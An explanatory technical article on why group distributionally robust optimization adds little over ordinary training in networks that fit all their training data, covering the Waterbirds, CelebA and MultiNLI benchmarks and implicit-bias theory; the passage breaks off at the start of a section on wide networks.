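# Why group distributionally robust optimization fails in overparameterized networks

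## Group DRO, worst-group error and models that fit all their training data

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model on data divided into known groups. Loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO lowers the average loss of whichever group has the highest. Researchers use it when a model does well overall but badly on a small part of the data. It works mostly as intended with small models, but it often adds little in neural networks large enough to fit every training example, unless something else keeps the network from fitting the data so closely.

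In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned ResNet50, an image-recognition network already trained on other photographs, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds against land backgrounds was only 60.0%. Their slides give test errors for the other three groups: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water and 21% for landbirds on water. We would expect this pattern from a network that relies largely on the background.

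The 97.3% average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. In the test set, unlike the training set, half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water, so Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. If every test image counts equally, the same four error rates give an average accuracy of about 87%.

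### The objectives and the measure

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for its loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. In classification the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Ordinary training, which the field calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

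$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

A group is a predefined part of the data, usually one combination of a label and a spurious attribute. A spurious attribute is a property that predicts the label in most of the training data but does not determine it, such as the background of a bird photograph. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Let $\hat L_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss in group $g$, and $\hat p_g$ the group's share of the training examples. The ERM objective is then $\sum_g \hat p_g \hat L_g(\theta)$, so a small group contributes little to it even when the group's loss is large. In the bird data, 56 of the 4,795 training pictures (1.17%) show waterbirds on land, and a large loss of 3 on every one of them adds only 0.035 to the average.

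Group DRO drops the shares and minimizes the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \hat L_g(\theta).$$

The result is usually measured by worst-group error. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the highest error rate in any group, $\max_g \Pr(\text{wrong label} \mid g)$, where the probability is over new examples from the group. Worst-group accuracy is one minus worst-group error. Group DRO therefore minimizes a loss on the training examples, while worst-group error counts mistakes on new ones.

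The maximum over groups is a special case of distributionally robust optimization, which goes back to an inventory problem that Scarf solved in 1958. This method looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set of possible test distributions. If the set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the model may be optimized for cases that never occur. Group DRO uses a narrower set, which contains all mixtures of the known groups with non-negative proportions $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that sum to one. Training requires a group label for every example, but the model gets no group label at test time.

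No mixture of groups has a higher loss than the worst single group. The loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g$, a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss attains that maximum. For example, with group losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6, an even mixture has a loss of 0.725, and moving weight to the fourth group raises the loss to at most 1.6. If two groups tie for worst, any mixture of the two has the same loss as either alone. Protecting against every mixture is therefore equivalent to protecting against each group on its own.

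### The online algorithm

Taken literally, the objective calls for a pass over the whole dataset before each step, to find out which group is currently worst. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping the proportions $q$ as running weights and updating them together with the parameters. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, describe the arrangement as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player picks $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss and the other picks $q$ to raise it. Each round has four steps, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also sets out in full:

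1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random, and then a training example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of its loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

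Suppose the four bird groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the first draw is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0 (the network gave the right label a probability of about 14%). That group's weight rises to $0.25 \times e^{0.2} = 0.305$. The four weights now sum to 1.055, so dividing by the sum leaves waterbirds on land with 0.289 and the other groups with 0.237 each. The gradient step is then multiplied by 0.289. If the next draw is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.05, that group's weight barely changes, from 0.237 to 0.238.

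Dividing by the sum does not change the ratios between weights, so if two groups start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights is $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{the difference between their summed losses so far})$. A group whose loss stays slightly higher than the others' for long enough ends up with most of the weight. A loss of zero multiplies a group's weight by one.

That rule can be a problem because a group's loss can stay high for reasons that have little to do with how well the model performs on it. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found this in speech recognition, where the standard loss tends to grow with the length of a recording. Their Spanish data had many long recordings, and group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best. Group DRO needs training losses that are roughly comparable across groups.

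In practice, Sagawa and colleagues draw small batches rather than single examples, and report that a run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier version of the algorithm, which Oren and others published in 2019, picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that if the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped), their own version's expected distance from the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The bound grows with the number of groups $m$. Soma and colleagues later improved it by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ and showed that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works as an optimizer for them is empirical.

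### Reweighting

An older and simpler remedy is reweighting, also called importance weighting. It multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its group's frequency:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

In the bird data, reweighting by inverse group frequency gives a waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4. These weights cancel the group frequencies in the average loss, leaving the sum of the group losses, $\sum_g \hat L_g(\theta)$, so all groups count equally regardless of size. Group DRO instead weights groups according to their current loss, so a small group that is easy to fit gets no extra weight.

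For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights always exists for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. These weights may differ from the inverse group frequencies, and finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points and one parameter, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

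### The three standard datasets

Most of the experiments on this subject use the three datasets with which Sagawa and colleagues worked.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.17%) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.85%) |
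| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word (0.74%) |

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing photo collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). They put 95% of the training waterbirds on water and 95% of the training landbirds on land, which gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. They balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, the held-out images they used to choose training settings, and acknowledge that a skewed validation set would probably make this tuning harder and noisier.

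CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. Dark-haired women (71,629) and dark-haired men (66,874) are about equally common, but 94% of the blond people are women. The test set has only 180 blond men, so estimates of worst-group accuracy are imprecise. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points for an ERM model, compared with 1.9 on Waterbirds. A gap of three or four points in worst-group accuracy between two methods on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

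Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "never" or "nothing". According to the group counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), 11,158 of the 14,671 training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, or 76%. A model can classify many of these pairs correctly just by spotting the word, but it will then misclassify pairs where the negation doesn't create a contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, for this task.

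### Fitting everything

A model is overparameterized when it has enough capacity to fit every training example, and it interpolates the data when it does so. Its training loss is then zero or, with logarithmic loss, tends to zero as training continues, because that loss reaches zero only in the limit of complete confidence. Whether a network is overparameterized also depends on the data. ResNet50 has about 25 million parameters, which is a lot for 4,795 pictures of birds. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that interpolating ImageNet, which has a million images in a thousand classes, may take about a billion parameters.

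By 2019, experience with neural networks had made it look outdated to treat zero training error as a warning sign. Textbooks had reasoned that a model that fits everything has also fitted the noise, and will do poorly on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It classified 100% of the training pictures and 89.05% of the test pictures correctly. Without the two usual safeguards against overfitting, random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large weights, it still fitted all the training data and scored 85.75% on the test. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the network fitted those perfectly too, and scored 9.78% on the test, which is chance level. The network therefore had the capacity to memorize the whole training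 set, but this did little harm when the labels were real.

Belkin and colleagues found that extra capacity could even reduce test error. They fitted a simple two-layer model of growing size to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error peaked at the size where the model could just fit all the images, then fell as the model grew further, eventually below the lowest error of any model below that size. They proposed that a larger model has more ways to fit the same data, some of them smoother, and that their procedure found these smoother fits because it always chose the solution with the smallest coefficients. On this account, the test error of a model that fits all its training data depends on which of the many perfect fits the training procedure finds.

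All of that evidence concerns average accuracy. The quantity that matters for a single group is its generalization gap, the difference between its test loss and its training loss,

$$\delta_g = L_g(\theta) - \hat L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the expected loss on fresh examples from the group. Measured in accuracy, the gap of the ERM network on Waterbirds is under half a point for landbirds on land and 40 points for waterbirds on land. The network classified every training picture in both groups correctly. An average that weights groups by their size hardly registers the second figure.

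Earlier research on distributionally robust optimization gave little reason to look for such gaps, because most of it dealt with models that could not reach zero training loss. Some were convex models of limited capacity, and others were generative language models, which keep a positive loss because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Soma and colleagues also tested a model that cannot fit all its training data, a linear classifier with 101 input features. It predicts who earns more than $50,000 from census records of 48,842 people, with six groups by race and gender. Because no such classifier fits everyone, lowering one group's loss has to raise another's, and the training objective determines which groups have the higher loss. In models like these, as Sagawa and colleagues point out in their slides, the worst group's training error is also close to its test error, so lowering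 one lowers the other. A ResNet50 that has fitted all 4,795 birds has no such trade-off between groups in training, and its worst-group training error is no longer close to its test error. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to that point on CelebA, group DRO and ERM reached the same worst-group accuracy.

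## Zero training loss is optimal for the average and for the worst group at once

Sagawa and colleagues explain this tie by arguing that a model with zero loss on every training example minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss. This argument has three premises.

1. No example has a negative loss.
2. Every group has at least one training example, so its share $\hat p_g$ is above zero.
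3. The model can bring the loss of all training examples to zero together.

The average training loss is $\hat L(\theta)=\sum_g \hat p_g \hat L_g(\theta)$. None of the terms is negative, so no single term can exceed the sum, and $\hat p_g \hat L_g \le \hat L$ for every group. Dividing by the share gives an upper limit on the worst group's loss. The lower limit holds because an average cannot exceed its largest member:

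$$\hat L(\theta)\;\le\;\max_g \hat L_g(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{\hat L(\theta)}{\min_g \hat p_g}.$$

If the average training loss is zero, the worst-group training loss is zero too, and neither can go lower. The two objectives then have the same minimizers, the models with zero loss on every example. Logarithmic loss only approaches zero, but a training run that drives its average towards zero also drives the worst-group loss towards zero.

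The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so an average training loss of 0.001 caps the worst-group loss at about 0.086. The same average caps it at about 0.12 on CelebA and 0.14 on MultiNLI. A group reaches its cap only if every other group has zero loss, and even a loss of 0.086 means that the network typically gives the right label a probability of about 92%. With two labels, a misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, because the right label got at most half of the probability. An average loss of 0.001 over 4,795 pictures adds up to 4.8, so the network can misclassify at most six of them.

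At an average loss of 0.1, the cap on the worst-group loss is 8.6, which allows the network to misclassify every waterbird on land. The bound therefore guarantees a low worst-group loss only when the average loss is very small, and strong weight penalties keep the average loss from getting that small.

The bound doesn't require group labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes an objective for data without group labels, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss. If $\alpha$ is close to the share of the smallest group, this objective is an upper bound on the worst-group loss. By the same reasoning, it is at most the average loss divided by $\alpha$, so it also goes to zero in a network that fits every training example.

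### Training to convergence with default settings

Sagawa and colleagues tested the argument by training networks until they fitted the data. They made 300 passes over Waterbirds, 50 over CelebA and 20 over MultiNLI, instead of the three that BERT's developers suggest. They kept the usual safeguards against overfitting. ResNet50 had batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and a small penalty on the squared size of the weights (a coefficient of 0.0001). BERT had dropout, which switches off random units during training, and no weight penalty. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and used the same rate for group DRO.

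| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy, training | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 100.0 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | ERM | 100.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 100.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 99.9 | 82.5 | 99.9 | 65.7 |
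| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 99.3 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 66.4 |

Worst-group training accuracy is at least 99% in all six cases, as the argument predicts. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not improve worst-group test accuracy in this regime. This fits the results on CelebA, and on MultiNLI, where the 0.7-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 that they report for an ERM model in a later comparison.

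In practice, "group DRO reduces to ERM" is only an approximation, and it is a poor one on Waterbirds, one of the three datasets, where group DRO gained 16.9 points. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so the sampling error of such a difference is only about 2.5 points. Sagawa and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so part of the gain could be luck, but probably not most of it. The gain is consistent with the argument, which shows that both models are close to optimal on both objectives but not that they are the same model.

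### The generalization gap

When every training loss $\hat L_g$ is close to zero, the worst-group test loss is approximately the largest generalization gap, $\max_g \delta_g$. The group DRO objective contains only the training losses ("group DRO only controls training error", in the words of their slides), so at that point it does not favor models with smaller gaps.

Accuracy drops more from training to test in the worst group than on average. On CelebA, the ERM network's average accuracy drops by 5.2 points and its worst-group accuracy by 58.8. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy drops by 58.9 points. On MultiNLI, the ERM model's average accuracy drops by 17.4 points and its worst-group accuracy by 34.2.

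The algorithm also stalls in this regime, because losses near zero barely change the group weights and the gradients shrink along with the losses. Before that, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a network may lower the worst group's training loss by overfitting its few examples, without learning to rely on the features that determine the label. The resulting classifier can be about as biased as one trained with ERM.

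### Data on which the loss cannot reach zero

The third premise depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose an input appears 100 times in the training set, 90 times with label A and 10 times with label B, and the two labels belong to different groups. The model has to make the same prediction each time. ERM gives label A a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 in the large group and 2.30 in the small one. Group DRO gives each label a probability of 0.5, so both groups have a loss of 0.69. Extra capacity can't make the two solutions match, because identical inputs have different labels.

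A wrong label on an input that occurs only once doesn't stop a large network from reaching zero training loss, as Zhang and colleagues showed with random labels. Label noise keeps the training loss above zero only when the same input, or one that the model can't tell apart from it, recurs with different labels. It does keep the expected loss on new examples above zero. Sagawa and colleagues removed the MultiNLI sentence pairs without annotator consensus and kept one label for each remaining pair, which a large model can memorize.

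Language models keep a positive training loss because the same opening words recur with different continuations, but this alone does not create a conflict between groups. If the probability of each next word in every context is the same in all groups, a model that gives the correct probabilities has the lowest achievable loss in every group. A conflict arises when, for example, news articles and product reviews continue the same opening differently and the text so far doesn't show which kind of text it is.

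The lowest achievable loss can also differ between groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers patient groups for whom hospitals recorded different tests. Even if the groups come from the same population, the one with fewer recorded tests can have a higher lowest achievable loss, and group DRO may then concentrate on a group whose loss can barely be reduced further. The paper proposes minimizing the largest excess loss, which is a group's loss minus its own lowest achievable loss. This cannot help a network that fits all its training data, because the lowest achievable training loss is then zero in every group and the excess loss equals the loss.

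### An earlier theorem about reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues credit Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, with the observation that reweighting matters little at zero loss. That paper examines when reweighting helps if the mix of inputs changes between training and test but the relation between input and label stays the same. It doesn't discuss zero loss directly.

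Its central theorem is that if one model has the lowest expected loss under every weighting in an allowed set, the solution $\bar\theta$ of the unweighted problem does too. The theorem requires equal weights to lie in the interior of the set, so that equal weighting is a mixture of any chosen weighting and some other one in the set. Under equal weights, $\bar\theta$ ties with the best model. If it did worse under the chosen weighting, it would have to do better under the other one, which is impossible because the best model has the lowest loss there too. A model with zero loss on every example is a special case of such a best model, since its loss is zero under every weighting and no model's loss can be negative.

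Wen and colleagues turned this into a test by training one model with equal weights and one against the worst allowed weighting, then comparing their losses under the worst weighting. With linear models, the losses differed significantly on a liver-disorder dataset and a car fuel-consumption dataset. With more flexible Gaussian kernel models, the difference was no longer significant. They suggest that choosing a better model class can be an alternative to reweighting. None of their models was a deep network, but their result agrees with the later work in that the weights matter less when a model can fit all the data better.

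### Equivalence with ERM for another reason

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, also proved that a worst-case objective can give the same classifier as ERM, but for a different reason that does not require zero training loss. They studied distributionally robust optimization in which each example has its own weight. The weights are non-negative, average one, and stay within an f-divergence of $\delta$ from equal weights. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are.

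Suppose first that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst-case weighting then moves as much weight as it can from the right answers to the wrong ones, and the amount it can move depends only on how many wrong answers there are. The worst-case error therefore rises whenever the ordinary error rises, until it reaches 100%. With the Pearson divergence (the average squared difference between the weights and one) and $\delta = 0.5$, a classifier with 10% ordinary error has a worst-case error of 31%, and one with 20% has 48%. The 31% is the same whether the mistakes are spread evenly or all fall on one kind of input. Below the 100% limit, ordinary and worst-case error rank all classifiers in the same order, so they have the same minimizers. At the limit, the worst-case distribution consists only of misclassified examples, as *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated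 Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes.

In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, and Hu and colleagues have two further theorems for that case:

- The first assumes access to the true distribution, a model class that contains every measurable function, and a classification-calibrated loss, meaning one whose minimizer makes the fewest possible mistakes. Logarithmic loss qualifies. Some solution of the worst-case problem then makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution.
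- The second covers finite data and any model with a single real-valued output that can be trained by gradients, including deep networks. Every stationary point of the worst-case objective, meaning a point where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that puts more emphasis on badly fitted examples. Under a mild condition, if the original loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper one is too, so training still aims at the classifier that is best for the training distribution. Hu and colleagues add that the steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

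All three theorems depend on being able to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues propose giving all examples in a group the same weight, and show that the theorems then no longer hold. They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, with classes as groups, and measured the worst test error over shifts in the class proportions. On a letter-recognition dataset, this worst error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% with a weight for each example and 22.5% with a weight for each class. The ordinary error there rose from 14.3% for ERM to 19.3% with class weights. On a dataset of satellite images, the worst error was 39.6% with class weights and 39.5% for ERM.

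Group DRO uses the same structure, so the theorems of Hu and colleagues don't explain why it fails in large networks. Their remedy depends on a trade-off between groups during training, which disappears once the network reaches zero training loss.

### Many models with zero loss

The argument does not determine which zero-loss model a training run will reach, and these models can differ greatly on new data. *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2020) examined classifiers that fit 500 handwritten zeros and ones perfectly, using 1,000 random features. Some had a very high test error, but they were extremely rare among the perfect fits. That study measured average error, and a typical perfect fit could still do badly on a group that makes up 1% of the data. Gradient descent can also reach different models under two objectives with the same minimizers, as the 17-point difference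 on Waterbirds suggests. Whether group weights matter therefore depends on whether they change which perfect fit gradient descent reaches.

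## Why gradient descent reaches the same model whatever the group weights

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one solution among the many that fit the training data. This tendency comes from the starting point and the directions in which the algorithm can move, and isn't written into the loss. For linear models and some extremely wide networks, researchers have proved that group weights don't change the implicit bias of gradient descent, so weighted and unweighted training end at the same model. For networks like those that Sagawa and colleagues trained, the evidence is mostly experimental, and there are exceptions.

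### Squared loss

The proof is shortest for a linear model, $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$, with more parameters than training examples and the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. Let example $i$ have weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$. The weights may change from step to step, as they do in group DRO. One step of gradient descent is then

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

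Everything in front of $x_i$ is a number, so each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The total change $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ therefore lies in the span of the training inputs, however long training runs. The group weights affect how much each input contributes, but they can't take the change outside that span.

Only one perfect fit is reachable in this way. Suppose there were two, and call their difference $v$. Both fit every training label, so $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every $i$. But $v$ is a combination of the inputs, $v=\sum_i c_i x_i$, so $v\cdot v=\sum_i c_i\,(v\cdot x_i)=0$ and $v$ must be zero. If the inputs are linearly independent, such a fit always exists, and any run whose training loss goes to zero must converge to it. When training starts from zero, it is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm, because any other perfect fit adds a component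 orthogonal to all the inputs, which increases the norm.

A linear model with parameters $\theta$ has two training inputs, $(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $(0,1,1)$ with label −1. A perfect fit needs $\theta_1+\theta_3=1$ and $\theta_2+\theta_3=-1$, so it has the form $\theta=(1-c,\,-1-c,\,c)$, where $c$ can be any number. On the new input $(0,0,1)$ the model predicts $c$, so different perfect fits can give different predictions.

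Starting from zero, gradient descent can only reach vectors of the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)=(a,\,b,\,a+b)$, whose third entry is the sum of the other two. In a perfect fit with third entry $c$, the first two entries sum to $-2c$, so $c=-2c$ and $c$ must be 0. Training therefore ends at $(1,-1,0)$ for any fixed positive weights, as long as the steps are small enough. With a step size of 0.5, the parameters change as follows.

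| Weights of the two examples | Parameters after 10 steps | Parameters after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.94, −0.94, 0.00) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.74, −0.52, 0.22) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | (0.52, −0.74, −0.22) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |

After 10 steps the weights have a large effect. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model predicts 0.96 for the first example, close to its label, but only −0.30 for the second. After 100 steps this difference has disappeared. The weights must stay positive, however. If the second example has zero weight throughout, training ends at $(0.5,0,0.5)$, which predicts 0.5 for that example, whose label is −1.

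### Generalized reweighting

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) applies this argument to many methods at once. It defines generalized reweighting as any procedure that, at every step, assigns the training examples weights that sum to one and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This class includes ERM and reweighting by inverse group frequency, which use fixed weights, and group DRO, which uses changing weights. In group DRO, each example's weight is its group's current weight divided by the size of the group.

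Their Theorem 1 uses the span argument to show that if the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to a perfect fit that depends on the starting point and the training data but not on the weights. Theorem 2 shows that the training loss does go to zero if each example's weight settles at a positive limit and the learning rate is small enough. With fixed weights, each step multiplies the weighted loss by at most $1-\eta\,q^*\lambda_{\min}$, where $q^*$ is the smallest weight and $\lambda_{\min}$ is smaller the closer the inputs are to being linearly dependent. A tiny weight on some example can therefore slow training, but it cannot change the final model.

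With squared loss, group DRO should meet the condition. The ratio of two group weights depends on the difference between the groups' summed losses. Once the losses shrink by a constant factor at each step, their sums are finite, so the ratio converges to a positive number.

Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They used ERM, reweighting and group DRO. All three training losses went to zero, the group weights of group DRO settled, and the three parameter vectors converged to the same point, with a norm of about 0.63. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that the assumptions can hold for group DRO as it is used in practice.

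### Logarithmic loss

Classifiers usually train on logarithmic loss, which no finite parameters minimize when the model can separate the classes. With labels 1 and −1, example $i$ has score $m_i=y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$, which is positive when the model classifies it correctly. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$, which is close to $e^{-m_i}$ for large scores. Once every score is positive, doubling all the parameters doubles every score and lowers every loss, so the parameters grow without limit during training. But the classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of the parameter vector, which can converge.

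Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that, on any linearly separable dataset, gradient descent converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from its decision boundary. This holds for any starting point and a small enough step size. Each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-m_i}$, where $m_i$ is its score. As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest scores contribute exponentially more than the rest, until only they matter. These are the support vectors, the training examples closest to the boundary. The parameter vector becomes a combination of them with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin classifier. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the largest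 margin singles out one classifier here, just as the smallest norm singles out one perfect fit under squared loss.

Weighting an example by $q_i$ is equivalent to lowering its score $m_i$ by the constant $\log q_i$, because $q_i e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\log q_i)}$. In Waterbirds, inverse-frequency weights make each waterbird on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land, which is equivalent to lowering the waterbird's score by 4.1 relative to the landbird's. That shift is large when scores are around 5, but it stays at 4.1 while scores grow without limit.

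The two-point example shows how slowly the shift loses its influence. Replace the loss by $e^{-m_i}$, use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, start from zero and take very small steps. After a long training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size), the parameters are close to

$$\big(\log t-0.84,\;\; -\log t+1.57,\;\; 0.73\big).$$

With equal weights the third parameter would be exactly zero. Unequal weights leave it at 0.73 for good, but the other two keep growing, so the direction tends to that of $(1,-1,0)$ either way. When $t$ is 1,000, the third parameter is still 9% of the length of the vector, and when $t$ is a million it is 4%. (Squared loss led to the same direction here because both points are support vectors. In general the two losses can lead to different classifiers.)

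Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the weighted case for linear models. They allow any fixed weights between $1/M$ and $M$, and show that the direction after $t$ steps differs from the max-margin direction $\theta^*$ by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

$\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, and $p^*$ gives each example's share in the max-margin solution. This share is zero unless the example is a support vector. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights $w$ are from those shares. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they change how fast the direction converges but not its limit. Putting more weight on the support vectors speeds up convergence.

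The bound guarantees very little for a training run of realistic length. For a linear classifier with 4,795 examples and the inverse-frequency weights of Waterbirds, $M$ is about 8 even after rescaling all the weights to minimize it. The numerator is then at least 16, while $\log t$ is 14 after a million steps. Two unit vectors differ by at most 2, so unless the margin is large or the constant is small, the bound guarantees nothing by then. Actual convergence may well be faster than the bound, but not much faster than logarithmic. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction approaches its limit at a rate of about $1/\log t$ while the loss falls as $1/t$, and that these rates are essentially tight. Halving the remaining error in the direction therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

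Whether the group weights affect the final model also depends on whether the data are linearly separable. Xu and colleagues show that if no linear classifier fits all the data, the parameters split into two parts. One part still grows in a direction that the weights don't affect, while the other converges to a finite value that depends on the weights.

### Whether group DRO's weights settle under logarithmic loss

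Xu and colleagues' result for linear models assumes fixed weights, but group DRO changes its weights during training. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to changing weights. Their Theorem 7 proves that the classifier converges in direction to the max-margin classifier if no example's weight fades to zero, the training loss goes to zero, and the classifier's direction converges. Their Theorem 8 proves that the loss and direction conditions hold when the weights converge to positive limits. Both theorems assume linearly independent inputs.

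The earlier reason to expect group DRO's weights to settle doesn't apply here, because logarithmic loss falls as $1/t$ and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ has no finite limit. If one group's loss stayed at twice another's, the difference between their summed losses would grow forever, and the lower-loss group's weight would shrink to zero.

Group DRO tends to prevent this, because a group that gains weight also gets larger updates, which lower its loss relative to the others. In the two-point example, with each point as its own group and loss $e^{-m_i}$, a calculation near the equilibrium shows that the two losses become equal and both weights tend to one half. More generally, if the classifier's direction converges to the max-margin direction and the group losses equalize, each group's weight should tend to its share of the sum of the max-margin classifier's support-vector coefficients.

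This heuristic suggests that the premise can fail. A group with no support vectors has a share of zero, so its weight would go to zero and neither theorem would apply. The conclusion probably still holds, though this argument does not prove it. All the examples in such a group lie farther from the boundary than the nearest ones, so removing them would not move the max-margin boundary.

Zhai and colleagues also ran their six-image experiment with logarithmic loss, for 10 million passes over the data. The group weights settled again, but the loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and training stopped. A loss of exactly zero also freezes the group weights, so we can't tell from this run whether they would have settled otherwise. When training stopped, the normalized parameter vectors of ERM and group DRO still differed by about 0.06. We would expect such a gap if they were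 converging at a logarithmic rate, but it could also be a lasting difference.

### Wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, so its gradient changes as it trains and the span argument does not apply directly. Zhai and colleagues get around this by approximating the network by its linearization, the straight-line extrapolation from its starting point:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f^{(0)}(x)+\big(\theta-\theta^{(0)}\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x).$$

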